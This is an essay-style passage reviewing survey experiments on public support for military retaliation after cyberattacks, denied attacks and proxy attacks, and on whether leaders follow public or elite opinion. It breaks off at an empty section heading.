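Marks (2019) reported in *The Cybersecurity 202*, a Washington Post newsletter, that the public might put extra pressure on leaders to keep a cyber conflict under control. But a public in which 42 per cent want airstrikes is not calm, and the percentages don't show that the rest would press for restraint. People who would not choose airstrikes themselves might still forgive a president who did.

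### Seven deaths on a train

Shandler, Gross and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, found that the means of attack no longer affected support for retaliation once people died. In October 2018 they showed 1,848 people in the United States, Britain and Israel a film that looked like a breaking news report. A pilot study of 180 people brought the total to 2,028 participants. The film carried the branding of NBC News, Sky News or Israel's Channel 2, and the same presenter appeared in all three countries.

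In one version of the film, terrorists derailed a train, killing seven passengers and critically injuring ten. In another, they stole tens of millions of dollars from passengers' credit cards. Each outcome was shown as either a conventional attack or a cyberattack whose culprit nobody had yet identified. A fifth group saw no film. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 6, their support for cyber strikes and missile strikes on the attacker's military and civilian targets.

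Support for retaliation after the deadly attacks was about equally high whether or not the terrorists used computers. After the theft by computer, it was about 0.4 points lower than after the deadly conventional attack. Shandler and colleagues conclude that a cyberattack has to kill before people demand military strikes as strongly as they would after conventional terrorism.

The effect is modest compared with that of political opinion. Each point to the right on a seven-point political scale raised support for retaliation by 0.2 to 0.3 points. The result came mainly from Britain and Israel, because American answers barely varied between the films. Shandler and colleagues suggest that Israelis may find it easier to picture a likely culprit, or that countries differ in how much they want revenge.

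This seems to contradict Kreps and Schneider, who found that Americans were less willing to retaliate for a cyberattack even after thousands of deaths, but the two studies asked different questions. Kreps and Schneider's figures concern airstrikes alone, while the other study's scale combined missiles with cyber strikes, so someone who preferred to respond with a cyberattack could still score highly. The use of film may also have made a difference. If people discount deadly cyberattacks because they can't imagine them, a realistic news report about a derailed train would make such an attack easier to picture.

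All four films made people angrier and more anxious than those who saw none, but only anger helped explain who wanted strikes. The researchers estimated its role by multiplying how much the films raised anger by how strongly anger went with support for retaliation. The result was about 0.10 points for cyberattacks and 0.11 for conventional ones.

These estimates have two weaknesses. First, the researchers assigned films at random but could not assign anger at random, so something else might have caused both the anger and the wish for strikes. They calculated that this other cause would have to be implausibly strong. Second, the baseline group, which saw no film, supported retaliation as strongly as people who had watched a deadly attack, so it is hard to say how much support anger added.

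The group that saw no film had to judge a response to an attack that nobody had described, and a follow-up study of 737 people confirmed that such respondents pictured an attack with many casualties. If a leader who wants to avoid retaliating admits that an attack occurred but says nothing about the damage, people may imagine something worse than what happened. He might do better to publish the casualty figure if it is low.

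### Why deaths count for more than money

Shandler and colleagues suggest that people see a cyberattack without deaths as closer to crime than to terrorism. A bank can also refund stolen money, while nobody can undo a death. The participants did not weigh these losses as American regulators would. Regulators value a life at roughly $10 million, which makes seven deaths equivalent to about $70 million, close to the amount stolen in the film.

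Large enough losses can still provoke people. Leal and Musgrave (2023), in *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace*, used a conjoint experiment, which randomly and independently varies the details of imaginary attacks, such as the attacker, the deaths and the economic damage, to estimate how much each detail changes the average answer. Americans preferred to answer a cyberattack with a cyberattack, but they accepted harsher responses as deaths and economic damage rose. They also favoured harsher responses to terrorist groups and state agencies than to individuals and civilian hackers.

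According to Inkstick's *Ladder Theory*, which summarises the study, respondents thought that billions of dollars of damage deserved about the same retaliation as several deaths. If that means $2 billion and seven deaths, they treated each death as equivalent to almost $290 million. The attacker's motive and the kind of victim, such as a hospital, a business or the armed forces, mattered less.

Leal and Musgrave found "no bright line" between severe and less severe attacks. Shandler and colleagues describe a threshold, but they tested only two outcomes, which cannot show whether demand for retaliation jumps at the first death or rises gradually. The conjoint experiment is better evidence on this question because it varied the amount of harm. It suggests that an attack that kills no one could still provoke demands for a harsh response if it did enough economic damage.

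Leal and Musgrave found that Americans judged domestic and international cyberattacks in broadly similar ways, and that pressure for a harsher response was greater when the attacker was an American citizen. This is some evidence against the idea that attacks provoke demands for force mainly by wounding national pride, though an attack on a prestige programme might be different.

### The SolarWinds survey

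In December 2020 Americans learned that Russian intelligence had exploited software from the company SolarWinds to steal information from the Pentagon, the Treasury and large businesses. The National Interest's *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack* reports a poll of 2,500 Americans taken in the following days. Politicians from both parties were calling for retaliation, but only 42 per cent of respondents chose an offensive response, by computer or physical force, as their preferred option. Another 42 per cent chose sanctions, 9 per cent a public denunciation of Russia, and 6 per cent no response.

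The poll also asked about a hypothetical physical, in-person attack, sponsored by Russia, that led to the theft of large amounts of personal data. More than two-thirds of respondents preferred to retaliate offensively. The apparently large effect of using physical means is uncertain because the poll compared a real event with an imaginary one, and the word "physical" may have made people think of violence.

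Of the respondents, 48 per cent had seen "some" or "a lot" of news about SolarWinds. Among them, 39 per cent supported a cyber response, compared with 27 per cent of those who had seen less. Learning of an attack may make people want to respond, but people who follow news about hacking may have been more hawkish already. An attack that disrupts daily life gets more attention. After a cyberattack stopped the flow of fuel through the Colonial Pipeline in May 2021, 85 per cent of Americans knew about it within a week, according to polling cited by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs.

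Joe Biden had promised to impose "substantial costs" for SolarWinds. In April 2021 his government formally blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service, expelled ten diplomats and announced sanctions. Sanctions were also the most popular single choice in the poll, but there is no evidence that public opinion shaped the decision.

### Can a cyber response satisfy the public?

If people prefer to answer a cyberattack with a cyberattack, a leader may be able to satisfy them without a missile strike. The Chicago Council also found that Americans support most kinds of retaliation short of conventional war after a cyberattack. The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) describes an experiment in which 52 per cent of the 800 participants chose to de-escalate, 30 per cent chose minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18 per cent wanted to go on the offensive.

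Shandler (2026), in *Cyber Conflict & Domestic Audience Costs*, tested whether a cyberattack can meet the expectations that a leader creates by threatening force. Tomz found that American presidents who make such a threat and then do nothing face disapproval. In Shandler's experiment, participants judged a president who had used either cyber or conventional force, and accepted even a minor, ineffectual cyberattack as forceful enough. He argues that leaders can use such attacks to back out of a crisis without losing support at home.

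People therefore seem to regard a cyberattack as mild when their country suffers it and as forceful when their president orders it. This may be because they judge an attack on their country by who got hurt, but judge a president only by whether he acted.

A cyber response can satisfy the public only if the public hears about it. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, Donald Trump called off airstrikes at the last moment. Within days newspapers reported that American forces had attacked Iranian military computers instead. The reports partly protected Trump from the charge of doing nothing, but Iranians could also learn from them that the United States had retaliated.

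This option makes the attacker's secrecy less useful, because it gives the target's leaders a fairly safe response even if everybody knows who attacked. It may not work after a deadly attack, though. Shandler's experiment began with a threat rather than with citizens' deaths, and people whose relatives had died in a train crash might not accept disabling a few computers as justice.

### From questionnaires to governments

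Respondents get a summary of the attack all at once, but the consequences of a real cyberattack can take months to emerge. In June 2025 a London hospital trust said that a criminal cyberattack on its blood-testing supplier a year earlier had contributed to a patient's death. People who learn of a death that late may react quite differently from people who watch a news report about seven deaths.

The participants are also a narrow group. Most of the studies used only Americans, often from Mechanical Turk, and none tested people in an autocracy. Shandler and colleagues included people in Israel and Britain, but their ethics board required them to exclude anyone with post-traumatic stress symptoms or a trauma in the previous two years. That may have removed some of the people with the strongest views on retaliation, especially in Israel.

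Participants answered minutes after reading or watching. Anger might fade over the following weeks, or funerals and speeches might increase it. As in Myrick's experiments on secrecy, participants did not hear an opposition leader attack the president. They also did not hear a general warn that retaliation could start a war.

None of the experiments shows that public opinion affects what governments do. Kreps and Schneider mention war games in which American decision-makers were more likely to ignore a cyberattack than to answer it with military force. The public was similarly cautious, but officials may have reached the same view for their own reasons. Shandler and colleagues cite a 2020 case in which Israel said it had repelled a cyberattack on its water supply, reportedly by Iran, and made no strong public military response. A few weeks later, American officials told The Washington Post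 that Israel appeared to have disrupted the computers of an Iranian port. That may be an example of the covert reply that the toy model allowed for.

### What this means for an attacker's secrecy

When hackers steal information or money, few people demand military strikes, so an attacker gains little by keeping the public uninformed. The United States blamed Russia for the SolarWinds hack within weeks, and its leaders could still choose sanctions over military strikes. In the toy model, attacks of this kind have a low D, which is the political damage a leader expects from doing nothing.

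The gain is larger for deadly attacks. Suppose D is 8 after a conventional attack and falls in proportion to the share of people who want airstrikes. Kreps and Schneider's figures then imply a D of about 6.1 after a cyberattack that killed as many people. If secrecy lowers the chance of public blame as much as in the earlier illustration, it restrains leaders whose own gain from retaliating falls within a range 3.3 wide after the cyberattack, compared with 4.3 after the conventional attack. Assuming that D is proportional to support for airstrikes is crude, since leaders may listen more to a loud minority than to a poll.

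An attacker who wants to avoid retaliation may therefore gain more by avoiding deaths and very large losses than by denying responsibility. Secrecy is most useful when an attack has killed people, but that is also when bereaved families and journalists have the strongest reasons to find out who did it.

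## Experiments on attacks whose author is uncertain or denies them, 2022–2026

When journalists or officials name the state behind an attack, people may not believe them, and the accused government may deny it. Several experiments test how much these doubts and denials reduce public demand for force. Each describes an imaginary attack to respondents and varies how sure the target's government is of who did it, whether the attacker admits responsibility, or whether it struck through a proxy, an armed group that a state sponsors but can disown.

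### How sure the government is

In *Responding to Uncertainty*, Kathryn Hedgecock and Lauren Sukin varied four features of an attack: whether it was cyber or physical, how much damage it did, how certain the attribution was, and how soon the attribution came. The last two, which they call covertness, made the largest difference. People were less willing to retaliate when the attack took a long time to discover or the government could not be sure who was behind it.

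Doubt about the culprit may help explain why Kreps and Schneider's respondents were less willing to answer a cyberattack with airstrikes. *Responding to Uncertainty* reports that a bombing also provokes people less when the culprit is equally uncertain, as we would expect if doubt was the reason.

Hedgecock and Sukin found high support for retaliation whatever the scale of the attack, but Leal and Musgrave's respondents wanted harsher responses as deaths and economic damage rose. Both results could be right if damage affects how harshly people want to retaliate more than whether they want to retaliate.

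Bloch and McManus (2024), in *Denying the Obvious*, point out that Hedgecock and Sukin's respondents saw only a terse statement from the target's government and no reply from the accused state. These conditions resemble the first day after an attack. Later, leaks, satellite images and a denial would give people more than one source to trust or distrust.

The design also shows how much depends on what the target's leaders choose to say. After al-Qaeda bombed the destroyer USS *Cole* in Yemen in 2000, Presidents Clinton and Bush both decided not to retaliate because they lacked evidence to "nail down responsibility with certainty". *Can you have it both ways?* (Pischedda, Cheon and Moller 2024) gives this as an example of an unclaimed attack that went unanswered. The presidents may have been sincere, but a leader who wants to avoid a fight has a reason to sound unsure, since doing so would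 calm the public if Hedgecock and Sukin are right.

### A blast at a base in Poland

Costantino Pischedda and Andrew Cheon tested what happens when the attacker denies responsibility. In May 2022, three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, they showed 854 US residents a story about a major explosion at a NATO base in Poland that supplied weapons to Ukraine. Every version said that Vladimir Putin had warned of "unpredictable consequences" if the supplies continued, and that intelligence agencies and independent analysts thought Russia was the likely culprit but had not ruled out an accident. Some respondents then read that Russia claimed responsibility, and others read that Russia denied it.

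Pischedda and Cheon report in their IGCC article that the denial made no significant difference to support for an air strike on a Russian base in Ukraine or for war against Russian forces there. It did make people less willing to give Putin what he wanted. The researchers suggest that an attacker who denies responsibility may look less determined and less likely to keep a promise to stop. Denying an attack may therefore make it harder to force a concession.

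A difference that is not statistically significant may still exist, and this scenario was likely to produce only a small one. Russia has nuclear weapons, so many Americans may have opposed war with it whether or not it confessed. The explosion was in Poland, and readers may have cared less than if it had been in the United States. Both response options were military, so the experiment could not detect a shift in support for sanctions. Everyone had also read Putin's threat, so the attack may have felt like nearly as much of a challenge when Russia denied it.

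### Three ways a denial could calm people

Bloch and McManus describe three mechanisms that could explain why a government would deny something everyone can see it did. These mechanisms can operate together.

The simplest explanation is uncertainty about who attacked. Some people will doubt even good evidence because they distrust the government and the press that supply it. Others will reject it because they dislike what it implies. Someone who dislikes war, for example, might reject proof that seems to call for one. Anyone unsure about the culprit has reason to fear hitting the wrong country.

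The second mechanism is reputation. People may want to retaliate so that other countries don't conclude that theirs is easy to attack. Bloch and McManus compare the target to a professor who forbids students to read other material in class. The professor can ignore a student reading on a phone, because he could plausibly have missed it, but a student who holds up a newspaper forces him to act. An attacker that denies the attack avoids publicly daring the target to respond, as Schelling's teenage drivers do to each other, even if the target's government admits that it knows who was responsible.

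The third, insult, concerns emotion rather than calculation. People feel humiliated when they think someone meant to lower their standing, and a denial suggests that the attacker did not mean to. Bloch and McManus answer the objection that a blatant lie is itself insulting by arguing that people sharp enough to see through the lie will probably also see that it serves another purpose.

In the toy model, uncertainty lowers q, the chance that the public blames the right state, while the reputation and insult mechanisms lower D, the political damage of doing nothing. Those two mechanisms could work even if everybody knew the truth. They might also influence the target's leaders directly, since leaders usually know who attacked but care about their country's standing. Bloch and McManus expect uncertainty to matter more to third states, which may want an excuse to stay out.

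Attackers' choice of target should depend on which mechanism is strongest. If denials work mainly through doubt, the most vulnerable targets are countries where people distrust their own government. If they work mainly through reputation, the best targets are countries that have many allies to reassure and would otherwise be among the most likely to escalate.

### Two sunk tankers

Bloch and McManus ran three experiments on Americans. Respondents read a short news report in which warships attacked American oil tankers in the Persian Gulf and sank two. In the first two experiments, independent observers said the attackers "looked like" Iranian or Qatari naval vessels. The accused country's foreign minister then either claimed responsibility or denied involvement.

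The third experiment again used an attack blamed on Iran, but with far more evidence. In the scenario, crews on several ships identified the attackers, the US government released satellite images, and foreign intelligence and independent reporters found that Iran's leaders had ordered the attack. Bloch and McManus concede that real cases rarely come with this much proof, but they wanted to know whether a denial could work even then.

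Respondents rated their support for condemnation, sanctions, airstrikes, and a declaration of war followed by invasion. The researchers combined the four ratings into a scale from 0 to 100. They also measured how sure respondents were of the culprit, how much they thought American credibility and deterrence would suffer if the United States did nothing, and how insulted they felt.

| | Iran, thin evidence | Qatar, thin evidence | Iran, overwhelming evidence |
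|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 954 | 477 | 492 |
| Date | September 2022 | September 2022 | July 2023 |
| Fall in support for escalation after a denial | Nearly 14 points | About 20 points | Under 3 points, short of the preregistered standard |
| Part of the fall linked to uncertainty | 4.4 points (32%) | 12.1 points (60%) | 5.3 points |
| Part linked to reputation | 3.0 points (22%) | 4.7 points (23%) | 1.7 points |
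| Part linked to insult | 1.4 points (10%) | 2.0 points (10%) | 0.8 points, not distinguishable from zero |

In the first experiment, the denial lowered average support for an airstrike by 22 per cent and for war by 19 per cent. These are falls in the average score on a scale from 1 to 5, not in the share of people who supported each action. Qatar's denial had a larger effect, probably because Americans found a denial from a friendlier country easier to believe.

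In the third experiment, overwhelming evidence cut the effect to less than a quarter of its original size. Bloch and McManus had registered a threshold of 95 per cent confidence in advance, and this result reached only 90 per cent, though it passed the threshold when the analysis adjusted for respondents' demographic characteristics. The denial significantly reduced support for condemnation and sanctions, but not for airstrikes or war.

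Bloch and McManus estimated the split between the mechanisms with the same kind of calculation that Shandler and colleagues used for anger. They did the calculation for each mechanism separately, so the shares may overlap.

Overwhelming evidence almost eliminated the total effect, but doubt still reduced support by about as much as when the evidence was thin. Apart from its effect through doubt, the Iranian denial in the third experiment raised support for escalation by nearly 3 points. This increase is not statistically distinguishable from zero, but it is consistent with some people seeing through the lie and resenting it. The denial also no longer made people feel less insulted.

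The experiments' main weakness is that no group read about an attacker who said nothing. They always compare a denial with a confession, so the 14-point gap may mean that denying an attack calms people, or that boasting about it enrages them. The difference doesn't matter to an attacker choosing between denying and confessing, but Israel usually does neither. Bloch and McManus expect silence and evasive statements to restrain the public less than a flat denial, though they did not test this.

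The evidence in the first two experiments was also thin enough to leave reasonable people in doubt. Ships that "looked like" Iranian ones might belong to someone else, and a denial, unlike a confession, doesn't settle whose they were. The first two experiments are therefore closer to tests of real uncertainty than of an implausible denial. Only the third clearly tests a nominally covert attack.

Respondents chose a response before they answered the questions about certainty, reputation and insult. Some may have adjusted their answers to fit that choice, which would exaggerate the importance of all three mechanisms.

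Bloch and McManus think their respondents believed denials because they distrusted the sources of evidence. They expect denials to become more effective as politics grows more polarised and AI makes fake evidence more convincing. Their data give only limited support to the distrust explanation. If it were right, denials should have had more influence on people who distrusted the government and the news. But of fifteen tests of whether the effect on escalation varied with hawkishness, national chauvinism or different kinds of trust, only three were significant, and they formed no pattern. The researchers reasonably take this as a sign that the results may apply in other countries, where people's attitudes differ, but it leaves the source of the doubt unexplained.

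All three experiments also put a weaker country against the United States. Bloch and McManus expect a denial to make less difference when the attacker is at least as strong as the target, because many people will oppose escalation anyway. Their reasoning fits the Polish experiment, where Russia was the accused country.

### Anger fills the gaps

Pischedda and colleagues started from a different puzzle. Scholars often say that the target of an unclaimed attack knows who did it while the rest of the world remains unsure. The target's secret intelligence can explain this, but allies who share intelligence also disagree. After the 2019 attacks on oil tankers in the Gulf of Oman, the United States blamed Iran, while Japan and Germany called the evidence insufficient, although Washington had worked hard to persuade them.

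Their explanation is that people whose country has been attacked are angrier. Psychologists have found that anger makes people feel certain and want to blame someone, and that angry people pay less attention to evidence that doesn't fit their view. People in other countries, who are calmer, leave open the question of who was responsible.

In one experiment, respondents read about a major terrorist attack that was probably the work of a fictional foreign armed group, which had not claimed it. The accounts differed only in whether the attack had hit the respondents' own country or another one. People whose own country was hit were substantially more likely to name the group with confidence, and anger accounted for part of the difference.

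This limits how much doubt an attacker can expect from the public it has just attacked. It also helps explain why suspicion alone is sometimes enough for war. When the American battleship *Maine* sank off Cuba in 1898, the cry "Remember the *Maine*, to Hell with Spain!" spread although nobody had established that Spain was responsible. By this account, a denial should work best on foreign governments and their voters, who are not angry and may prefer not to know who was responsible.

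The experiment used a terrorist group rather than a state, and it measured blame but not the effect on retaliation, which Pischedda and colleagues leave for others to study. An angry public that is sure of the culprit would presumably be more likely to support force. But in the tanker experiments, where the respondents' own country was also the victim, respondents still had doubts, and those doubts reduced support for force. Anger may reduce the effect of a denial without eliminating it.

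### Proxies

A state can also distance itself from an attack by having someone else carry it out. Williamson (2024), in *Do Proxies Provide Plausible Deniability?*, tested this with three surveys of Americans, who read about hypothetical attacks by Chinese, Russian and Iranian actors. According to Sukin and Hedgecock (2026), in *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, Williamson found that people blamed a sponsoring state less when a proxy carried out the attack, but were as ready to use force against the proxy as against a state that sponsored it. They add that proxies seem to give the sponsor deniability without reducing escalation.

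Sukin and Hedgecock ran their own experiment on 735 cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy. Most would soon be army officers, and some would have to decide whether to respond to a small attack or pass the decision up the chain of command. Cadets also tend to be more hawkish than civilians.

The cadets read that a force had crossed the Somali border and attacked American troops in a coastal city, causing casualties among four US soldiers and eight Somali civilians. Depending on the version, the attacker was the Iranian army, an insurgent group sponsored by Iran, or an insurgent group with no named sponsor, and it used either cyber means or weapons. Each cadet then chose one response from a fixed list. They could order a physical strike, a cyberattack or sanctions against either a state or the insurgents, denounce the attack, or do nothing.

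Sukin and Hedgecock counted a response as escalation if it moved from cyber to physical force, or from attacking insurgents to attacking the state behind them. By this measure, 40.7 per cent of cadets escalated after a cyberattack, against 5.0 per cent after an armed one. Cadets also escalated more often after attacks by insurgents (27.5 per cent) than after attacks by Iran's army (13.5 per cent). The researchers conclude that deniable attacks are more likely to provoke escalation.

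Much of the apparent contradiction with the other experiments comes from the list of responses, which left more ways to escalate after lower-ranked attacks. A cadet who read that Iran's army had made an armed attack could not escalate, because nothing on the list ranked above a physical strike on Iran. A cadet who read about a cyberattack by an insurgent group could escalate with a physical strike on the insurgents or their sponsor, or with a cyberattack on the sponsor.

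Sukin and Hedgecock recognise the problem but reply that real governments face the same limit, since a country that has suffered a severe attack has fewer ways to escalate. They also compared the cadets' choices with what they would expect from random picks.

| Attack by an Iranian-sponsored group | Response | If cadets chose at random | What cadets chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| By cyber means | Escalate | 43% | 54% |
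| By cyber means | Match the attack | 14% | 30% |
| By cyber means | De-escalate | 43% | 16% |
| By weapons | Escalate | 29% | 9% |
| By weapons | Match the attack | 14% | 48% |
| By weapons | De-escalate | 57% | 43% |

Cadets escalated more often than chance would predict after the cyberattack, and much less often after the armed attack. So random choices from the list could not have produced the result.

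The check doesn't rule out that many cadets wanted the same response whatever had happened. If every cadet always chose a physical strike on the insurgents, Sukin and Hedgecock would record escalation after a cyberattack by insurgents, a matching response after an armed attack by insurgents, and de-escalation after an armed attack by the Iranian army. Escalation would then look far more common after deniable attacks, although no cadet had reacted to deniability.

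The cadets were slightly less rigid. Only 12 per cent answered an armed attack with a cyberattack, while about a third answered a cyberattack with physical force. Many tried to respond with the same kind of attack. But the most common response to both kinds was to target a proxy group, so part of the escalation the experiment measured probably reflects a steady preference for attacking insurgents.

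Their choice of target is easier to interpret, and it shows that using a proxy reduced support for striking Iran. When the Iranian army attacked, 27 per cent of cadets wanted a physical strike on Iran. When an Iranian-sponsored group attacked, only 7 per cent did, even though 71 per cent of the cadets given that scenario thought the group had strong ties to Iran.

Of the 245 cadets who read the version of the story that named no sponsor, 58 per cent guessed that there was one, but they disagreed about which state it was. Forty-four picked Iran, 29 China and 20 Russia. Only 8 per cent wanted to retaliate against the state they suspected, while 72 per cent wanted to attack the insurgents.

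The cadets also explained their choices in their own words. The most common word stem was "proport", as in proportionate, and many wrote about deterring the next attack without starting a larger war. One thought that physically attacking Iran would cause "way too much conflict in the long run". Only a few worried that the United States would look wrong to others if it could not prove Iran's role.

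In the toy model, this means the cadets were thinking mostly about C, the danger of escalation, and B, what a response would gain. A proxy gives the target's leader someone to punish at less risk than attacking the sponsor, who escapes retaliation. Hitting the proxy is a limited reply, like Iran's missile attack with advance warning in 2025, except that here the attacker has made the less risky option available. Cadets face no election, though, so their answers could not show how voters would change the calculation.

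The Somali story includes no denial. Sukin and Hedgecock treat cyber means and proxies as deniable in themselves, so their experiment tests the effect of how an attack is carried out rather than of what the attacker says afterwards.

### How the findings fit together

The experiments disagree less than they appear to, because they define escalation differently. Bloch and McManus measured how much people supported each response, while Sukin and Hedgecock measured whether a response went beyond the attack that provoked it. Both found that fewer people want to strike the state responsible when it denies the attack or acts through a proxy.

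The experiments on denial also agree more than they first appear to. Pischedda and Cheon found that denial had no significant effect on support for air strikes or war against Russia, and Bloch and McManus found none on support for those two responses against Iran when the evidence was overwhelming. The large effects that Bloch and McManus did find came from scenarios with thin evidence and a weaker attacker. Thin evidence cannot fully explain the difference, since the Polish story left open the possibility of an accident and the denial still changed little. Russia's power or Putin's advance threat of retaliation probably mattered too.

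A denial therefore seems to protect an attacker most when its guilt is uncertain and the target is in a position to retaliate. It protects less once the evidence is public and convincing. Using a proxy may protect an attacker more reliably, because it drew the cadets' response away from Iran even when most of them thought Iran was closely involved.

The toy model gives a rough estimate of how much a denial reduces public pressure to retaliate. In the earlier illustration, the public learned of an open attack and blamed the right state with a probability of 0.81, and D was 8, so public pressure added about 6.5 to a leader's reasons to retaliate. Suppose support for escalation averages 60 on Bloch and McManus's scale when the attacker confesses, which is an invented figure, and pressure on leaders falls in proportion to support. The denial in the first tanker experiment then removes about 1.5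 of the 6.5, and the denial in the third about 0.3, compared with 4.3 for the secrecy in the earlier illustration. On these numbers, an obvious lie can change a leader's decision only if the leader was already close to holding back.

Every respondent in these experiments knew that an attack had happened, so none of the experiments tests an operation that stays fully secret, as the Soviet air war over Korea did for most Americans. A survey can hardly test such an operation, because asking people about an attack reveals it. Evidence on complete secrecy has to come from historical cases like Korea.

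## Whether hawkish pressure comes from the public or from elites

The last step in the public pressure argument is that leaders do what the public wants. Surveys of ordinary people cannot test this, so researchers have run experiments with politicians and officials.

### Politicians who read a poll

In 2015 a survey asked current and former members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, to imagine that ten terrorists had come out of a tunnel from Lebanon, planning to take hostages. The army caught some, but others escaped back across the border, and several soldiers were wounded. The government was considering an attack on the terrorists' bases, and the security establishment was divided. A computer then assigned each member to read either that more than 75 per cent of voters wanted the attack and citizens were demonstrating for it, or that the same share opposed it and citizens were demonstrating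 against it.

*Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies* (Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo 2019) reports that members of Israel's parliament were more willing to attack when the public was in favour. They also expected heavy political damage from defying the public. The questionnaire asked about both going to war against the public's wishes and refusing a war the public wanted. The damage from refusing is close to D in the toy model, the political damage of doing nothing.

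According to the paper's *Supplementary Information*, only 87 of the 288 people contacted answered the survey, and about three-quarters of those were former members with no seat to lose. The two experimental groups differed by 16 percentage points. With roughly 43 people in each group, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance, but later experiments with other politicians and officials found similar gaps.

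| Who answered | The decision | Rise in support when the public was in favour |
|---|---|---|
| 87 current and former Knesset members | Attack bases in Lebanon | 16 points |
| British members of parliament | Military patrols in the South China Sea | 19 points |
| American military officers | Operations in Somalia | 15 points |
| 103 British members of parliament | Nuclear strike on Iran after a chemical attack | 16 points |
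| 406 British government employees | The same | 16 points |
| 420 American government employees | The same | 23 points |

Jonathan Chu and Stefano Recchia ran the South China Sea experiment, which gave members of parliament poll results on a policy that Britain was actually pursuing. *Atomic responsiveness* (Smetana, Sukin and colleagues, 2025) reports the nuclear experiment and compares its results with those of the others. Respondents imagined advising their president or prime minister after Iran had killed at least 4,700 of their country's troops with missiles and nerve agents. Some read that 81 per cent of the public supported a nuclear response, and others read that 81 per cent opposed it.

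Public opinion swayed some of these people but not most. Even with 81 per cent of the public in favour, only 35 per cent of the British legislators said they were likely to recommend the nuclear strike. Real leaders rarely see a poll that clear, and they must also consider party colleagues, generals and allies, whom the experiments mostly left out.

Smetana and colleagues also tested a scenario in which a North Korean nuclear attack killed more than 4,000 British or American troops and tens of thousands of South Koreans. Public support raised willingness to recommend a nuclear reply by only 9 to 11 points, and in most of the groups the difference could have been due to chance. Officials may already have seen strong reasons of their own to reply in kind. In the toy model, this would be a high B, the leader's own gain from retaliating.

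The same respondents expected foreign leaders to follow public opinion. In a war between India and Pakistan, 61 per cent of the American employees thought India likely to use nuclear weapons when they read that most Indians opposed doing so, compared with 82 per cent when they read that most Indians supported it. If a government planning an attack assumes that the target's leaders obey their voters, it may rely too much on hiding its role from those voters.

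Voters can also influence the response to an attack long before it happens, by choosing who will make the decision. Tomz and colleagues asked Israelis and Americans to choose between imaginary parties or candidates whose features varied at random. Security policy mattered about as much as economic and religious policy, and far more than gender, race or experience. A hawkish public can therefore elect a leader who will want to retaliate even if the attack is kept secret.

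### The people a leader has to bargain with

In *The Insiders' Game* (2024), Elizabeth Saunders, a political scientist at Columbia University, disputes this research's emphasis on the public. According to Stanford FSI's summary of the book (2024), the main constraints on decisions about war and peace come from elites. Saunders concentrates on legislators, military leaders and a president's senior advisers. They can provide things a president needs, such as votes, expertise and the appearance of unity, and he bargains for their support by changing the policy, offering favours on other issues or controlling what they know.

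In an interview with Democracy Paradox's *The Last Episode* (2024), Saunders objected that scholars compare autocratic elites with democratic voters when they should look at elites in both systems. Weeks had argued that many autocrats answer to insiders. Saunders argued that democratic leaders mostly do too, although their insiders can also appeal to voters.

Barack Obama's decision on Afghanistan in 2009 fits her argument. His commander there, General Stanley McChrystal, wanted about 40,000 more troops. In September someone leaked McChrystal's assessment to The Washington Post. It warned of failure without more troops. The public was divided and many Democrats were opposed. In December Obama announced 30,000 more troops and a date to start withdrawing them. This looks like a bargain with the generals, and the leak had made it politically harder to refuse them.

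Elites can also push towards restraint. On 29 August 2013 the British House of Commons voted 285 to 272 against a government motion on military action in Syria, the first such defeat for a prime minister since 1782. In *No, prime minister*, Kaarbo and Kenealy studied the debate and leaders' statements and found that party leadership and divisions within parties mattered most. Polls showed that most Britons also opposed strikes, so the vote does not prove that David Cameron would have ignored the public if his party had been united.

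Saunders's distinction would matter less if elites and publics wanted the same things. *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), by the Harvard political scientist Joshua Kertzer, combines 162 comparisons from experiments run on both elites and ordinary people. The two groups responded more alike than political scientists tend to assume. Kertzer also compared their foreign policy attitudes over 43 years and found that much of the gap came from the makeup of the elite group, such as the share who were men or had degrees, rather than from their expertise.

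This makes the survey experiments on attacks somewhat useful for predicting how officials would react. But it also means a leader and his advisers may feel much the same anger as voters, and feel it as soon as the intelligence report arrives.

Officials can also misjudge the public. In paired surveys between 2004 and 2024, American foreign policy elites consistently underestimated how much the public supported an active role in the world. After American soldiers died in Mogadishu in 1993, the Clinton administration decided to leave Somalia because it expected public opinion to turn, although polls showed the public was more patient than it assumed. Officials who think the public is isolationist should, if anything, expect less punishment for leaving an attack unanswered. If the fear of a vengeful public that Nitze described in Korea was mistaken, it was an error in the opposite direction.

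### Who leads opinion

Elites can also create the pressure they say they are under through elite cues, which are signals from politicians, officers or commentators that shape what the public thinks. Guisinger and Saunders (2016), in *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues*, argue that the effect of these cues depends on the issue. New information can change many minds if many people disagree with the experts and the parties are not far apart, but if the issue already divides the parties, people judge a cue by who gives it and discount those from the other side.

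The morning after a building is bombed, hardly anyone has a partisan opinion about who did it. By this reasoning, the first officials to name a culprit should have unusual influence, and they should lose it once the accusation becomes a partisan issue.

Senior officers seem to reduce public support for using force more when they oppose it than they increase support when they favour it. James Golby, Kyle Dropp and Peter Feaver surveyed 5,500 American adults in 2012 about using force abroad. CNAS's *Public Endorsements by Senior Military Influence American Attitudes* (2013) reports that support fell by 7 percentage points when respondents heard that senior officers were opposed, and rose by only 3 when they heard that officers were in favour. A president who wants to leave an attack unanswered would therefore benefit from a general who publicly advises restraint. The survey concerned interventions,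 though, and people may listen less to cautious generals when their own country has been attacked.

Kertzer and Thomas Zeitzoff doubt that the public depends on elites this much. If people only repeated what politicians told them, they would not disagree so often with united politicians. Epicenter's *Elite Cues or Social Cues* summarises their view that the public may lack information but has principles. In five survey experiments published in 2017, they found that cues from social peers were at least as strong as cues from political elites.

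This matters most after an attack that people can see. People who saw an attack can stir up one another's anger without prompting from politicians, but they can't discuss one known only from a classified report. Chinese leaders face a similar problem online, although Weiss and Dafoe's experiments suggest that tough rhetoric can satisfy some of the anger.

Governments also bypass the public. Maxey, a political scientist who has studied the legacy of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, thinks public opinion is less of a challenge for American democracy than elites who "strategically misuse or bypass public consent".

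### The balloon over Montana

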